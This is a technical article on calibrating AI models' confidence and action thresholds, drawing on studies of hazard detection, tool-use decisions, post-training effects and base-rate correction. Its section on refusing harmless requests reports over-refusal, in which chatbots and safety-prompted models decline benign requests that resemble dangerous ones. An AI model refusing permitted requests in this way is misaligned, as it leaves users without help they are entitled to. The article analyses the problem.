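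In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a reward term for stating confidence accurately. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining several passages, some of which the researchers removed.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other tasks |
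|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, calibration error fell on HotpotQA, because accuracy rose by more than confidence did, but grew on tasks outside the training data. The ordinary model's confidence was also no better than guessing at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.50.

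The extra term subtracts (q − outcome)², where q is the stated confidence and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is smallest when q equals the chance that the answer is right. If that chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 points for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 1.

If a model stated accurate probabilities, designers could set its threshold for any balance of harm between misses and false alarms, but the method isn't ready for rare hazards. He et al. found that a model trained this way stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, which is too coarse for a system that should act at 1%. An average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is also far too large for such a low threshold.

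*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that models express high certainty in wrong answers based on degraded images. *VL-Calibration* (2026) uses a reward that treats a model's confidence in what it sees separately from its confidence in its reasoning. This separation seems sensible for a camera that has to work in fog, since fog makes the image less reliable without weakening the reasoning.

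### Forty-four models and the decision to act

The image models in the previous section mostly declared hazards too readily, whereas open text models mostly lean toward inaction when deciding whether to act on a situation. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 open text models in October 2026 with FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions about using tools.

A typical FLIPACT question describes a very dry room and asks whether using a humidifier is a wise choice. Other versions swap the humidifier for an industrial dehumidifier, the dry room for a dangerously wet one, or both. All four questions require the same knowledge about the tools, and whether to act depends only on the match between tool and room. Each question has an evidence score from −3 to +3, which counts how many steps closer to normal the tool would bring the room. The right answer is yes if the score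 is above zero.

The researchers plotted how often a model answered yes against the evidence score and fitted a curve. The curve's slope measures sensitivity, the counterpart of d′. The criterion is the score at which the curve crosses 50%, and a positive value means the model is biased against acting. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate well, 18 had a positive one.

In nine of those 21, the share of yes answers never reached half at any score, so the crossing point comes from the fitted curve rather than from observed answers. The sign of the criterion is therefore more reliable than its size. Some of the reluctance was also just a bias toward answering "No". When the researchers asked "Is using the tool a mistake?" and removed this bias, four of 16 models showed little reluctance, while the other 12 were still reluctant.

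Two releases of the model Mistral-Small-24B scored +2.18 and −1.10. An engineer who replaced the first with the second would have swapped a model that was slow to act for one that was too quick. The releases are the same size, so size can't explain the difference, and Dong and colleagues don't identify what in the training caused it.

The engineer could not have used either figure to set the threshold for another job. Across models, the criterion on FLIPACT did not correlate with the criterion on When2Call, a test of whether a model should call a software tool, so developers have to measure the criterion on the task in question.

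The models also responded to whether an action would help, but not to how much. They were no more likely to accept a tool that would bring the room three steps closer to normal than one that would bring it one step closer. Under the expected-cost rule, an action that prevents more harm should have a lower threshold. These models didn't make that adjustment, so a system that uses one would have to adjust the threshold separately.

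### Moving the criterion on purpose

Dong and colleagues then changed the criterion deliberately. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated its own yes answers from its no answers, and steered the model by pushing its activity along that direction. Next they distilled the change into the model's weights by training an unsteered copy to give the same answer probabilities as the steered model. For comparison, they trained other copies on the correct answers. They trained on half of the questions and measured the results on the other half.

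| Model | Criterion at first | Criterion after distillation | Criterion after training on answers | Slope at first | Slope after distillation | Slope after training on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 |
| gemma-3-12b | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 |
| Mistral-24B | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 |

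Distillation moved the criterion towards acting in all four models, though the change in gemma-3-12b was just short of statistically significant. It did not significantly change the slope in any model, but the data can't rule out a meaningful change in Qwen3-8B and Mistral-24B. Training on the correct answers changed both the criterion and the slope. It raised accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points, compared with one to five for distillation, as expected when only training on the correct answers improves discrimination.

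The distilled models became more likely to act on all six outside benchmarks, whereas the better discrimination from training on answers appeared only on FLIPACT. Accuracy rose where a distilled model had previously acted too rarely and mostly fell where it had already acted too often, by about ten points in one case.

### The same models before and after post-training

FLIPACT compares finished models, so it can't show what post-training did to any of them. In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Each model judged whether a human or an AI had written a given German chat message, newspaper article or textbook summary.

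On identical prompts, post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. The base models were already poor judges, and several had a negative d′, meaning they rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. Linear probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ between 1.35 and 3.70 depending on the kind of text. The models again had evidence that their ratings didn't use, and post-training mostly made them use it worse.

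Some models have a public checkpoint from each stage of post-training. In these models, most of the drop in d′ came during fine-tuning on example answers, so RLHF doesn't seem to be the main cause. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at that stage and barely changed during the later stages, which used preferences and rewards.

Post-training can also help. Several base models were bad at judging whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, although their internal activity contained the answer, and post-training fixed this. Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labelled examples from the news. The model got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages but began ranking chat messages the wrong way round. A company that fine-tunes a hazard detector on photographs from one site should therefore test it on photographs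 from its other sites.

As the previous section showed, telling the models what share of the texts came from an AI moved their criterion. Base models reacted too little to this information, and most post-trained models reacted too much. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of an "AI" answer by 16. In the base models, it multiplied them by between 1.2 and 4. In five of the six post-trained models, the factor was between about 40 and 56,000, partly because post-trained models give more extreme scores in general. The effect also depended on phrasing. For Gemma 3 4B, naming the human share first cut the factor from about 42,000 to 270.

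Telling a post-trained model that only 1% of scenes are hazardous may therefore reduce its alarms far more than that rate justifies. If the model's scores are available, it is safer to leave the base rate out of the prompt and subtract 4.6 from them afterwards.

### Comparisons on images

FLIPACT and Laubrock's study both concern text. Researchers have barely measured how RLHF alone affects visual detection. Two comparisons of vision-language models before and after tuning come closest, but neither involves hazards.

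Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, tuned LLaVA-1.5 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They then asked it whether particular objects were in a picture. The false-alarm rates, d′ and c below are calculated from the accuracy and hit rates they report.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
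|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 79.1% | 8.9% | 2.16 | +0.27 |
| After standard DPO | 78.1% | 8.1% | 2.18 | +0.31 |

The criterion became slightly stricter and d′ hardly changed. The difference is small enough to be noise, and the researchers give no estimate of uncertainty. The change was much larger when the model described pictures freely. On one test, the rate of invented objects fell from 53% to 38%, while on another the descriptions covered slightly less of what was in the pictures. Checking a tuned model only with yes-or-no questions could therefore miss most of the tuning's effect.

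The test set-up mattered more than the tuning. In the *CAST* paper, the same LLaVA model had a criterion of about −0.2 on questions from an easier part of the same benchmark. Harder questions should produce more false alarms, but Alqahtani and colleagues, who used the harder questions, measured half as many. The most likely reason is a difference in the prompt or some other setting.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, asked three models 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying pictures, so the right response was to decline. They compared fine-tuning on example answers with three methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers. The table shows the share of questions each model declined.

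| Model | Before | Example answers | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 14% | 88% | 40% | 84% | 20% |
| InternVL3-8B | 27% | 90% | 31% | 87% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35% | 95% | 89% | 94% | 39% |

The same training method can affect two models very differently. DPO raised the share by 4 or 5 percentage points in InternVL3-8B and by 54 in Qwen, so a developer can't predict the new threshold from the training method alone.

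None of the tuned models declined when the researchers asked what was in the picture, which is reassuring, but that question is a very easy test for false alarms. The researchers didn't include answerable questions that resembled the unanswerable ones, so the results can't show whether the models got better at noticing missing evidence or just became more likely to decline. In some tuned models, up to a third of the replies contained both a refusal and an attempted answer. A system that acts on such replies would need a rule for interpreting them.

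### Refusing harmless requests

Chatbots sometimes refuse a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. This is called over-refusal, and it is a false alarm, with a harmful request as the hazard and refusal as the action. If raters penalize harmful answers far more than needless refusals, the model maximizes its reward by refusing even when the probability of harm is low.

Rare hazards make this worse, as they do for cameras. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, about 95% of its refusals are mistakes.

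*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) measured discriminability (d′) and the criterion (c) for 13 models under eight families of system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The prompts mainly moved the criterion. A stricter prompt therefore catches more harmful requests largely by making the model refuse more often, including when requests are harmless.

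A safety prompt can make a model decline more requests even when they aren't dangerous. Suresh and colleagues added an instruction to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones normally. All their questions were harmless, but the instruction raised the share that InternVL3-2B declined from 14% to 27%. The model gave safety as its reason in only about 1% of its replies. Declining was the right response, because the questions couldn't be answered from the pictures. The two larger models changed much less.

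Over-refusal is milder than most false actions because the user can rephrase the request, whereas a driver can't undo the braking when a car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle.

### Resetting the threshold after an update

A new version of a model needs a new threshold, even if its developer reports only improvements. To set it, engineers first need labelled cases that come from the place of use and that nobody has trained on. They then run the old and new versions on these cases with the exact prompt they will use. Even the order of the prompt's parts can change the results. In experiments by Suresh and colleagues, moving one instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by 8 percentage points in two of the three models and raised them by 15 points in the third.

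A new threshold restores the old behaviour if only c has moved, but not if d′ has fallen, in which case the old version may be the better choice. For a camera with d′ = 2 and a neutral threshold, a test on 500 hazardous and 500 harmless cases estimates c to within about 0.1 and d′ to within about 0.2. That is precise enough to detect a jump like the one between the two Mistral releases, but not a subtle drift.

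The next step is to turn scores into probabilities. A standard method fits two numbers, a and b, to the labelled cases:

log-odds of a hazard = a × score + b

The number b removes a constant offset, such as the one a balanced training mix creates. The number a corrects scores that are too extreme, as they tend to be after reinforcement learning. If a is 0.5 and b is 0, a stated 98% becomes 87.5%. As long as a is positive, the ranking of the cases stays the same, so the correction repairs calibration without improving d′.

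The result holds only at the base rate of the labelled cases. If half of those cases are hazards but only 1% of real scenes are, the engineer subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds again before comparing the probability with p*. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, stresses that a change in base rate affects how to evaluate a detector as well as how to calibrate it and set its threshold.

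*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how large the error can be. A detector averaged 95.5% precision on two collections in which nearly all cases were real, but only 18.3% on a third, where about one case in ten was real. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7% from the third collection's base rate.

A balanced test can even favour the wrong model. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images had 9.4 times the false-alarm rate of a single detector. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of the single detector's alerts would be right, but only 13% of the ensemble's.

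When the new base rate is unknown, an algorithm can estimate it from the model's scores on unlabelled cases by alternately updating the estimate and recalculating the probabilities. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), this reduced one model's calibration error on only two of five text datasets, so engineers should check the estimate against a labelled sample.

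For ordinary errors, the adjustment can be made with little labelled data. Dong and colleagues found that steering every model towards acting lowered accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and test. When they used 50 labelled examples from each test to choose the direction and strength of the shift, accuracy fell in only one combination. Adding a constant to the score of one answer word worked about as well on tests that had such a word.

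Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, is a poor substitute. Cacioli found that raising it moved both the criterion and the separation of the scores. It also changed the answers, and one model's accuracy on factual questions fell from 59% to 34%.

Fifty examples are far too few to estimate the rate of rare errors. Suppose a braking system has driven n kilometres without braking falsely. If its true rate of false braking is r per kilometre, the chance of this is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n. To show at this confidence level that false braking happens less than once per 100,000 km, the car must drive about 300,000 km without any. One false braking raises the requirement to about 470,000 km, and two raise it to about 630,000 km.

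These distances must represent the roads, weather and traffic that the car will meet, and each model update resets the count to zero. Engineers can save most of the driving by running the new version on recordings from earlier drives and counting how often it would have braked. They have to choose the threshold on one set of recordings and test it on another, because a threshold picked to give no false braking on a recording will give none when tested on it again.

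The same rule applies to misses, so a detector that catches all 300 hazards in a test may still miss up to 1% of hazards overall. Where one scene in 1,000 is hazardous, collecting 300 hazards would take about 300,000 scenes, so most developers will have to stage them, with mannequins in front of the car or a colleague walking up to a robot arm that has its power switched off.
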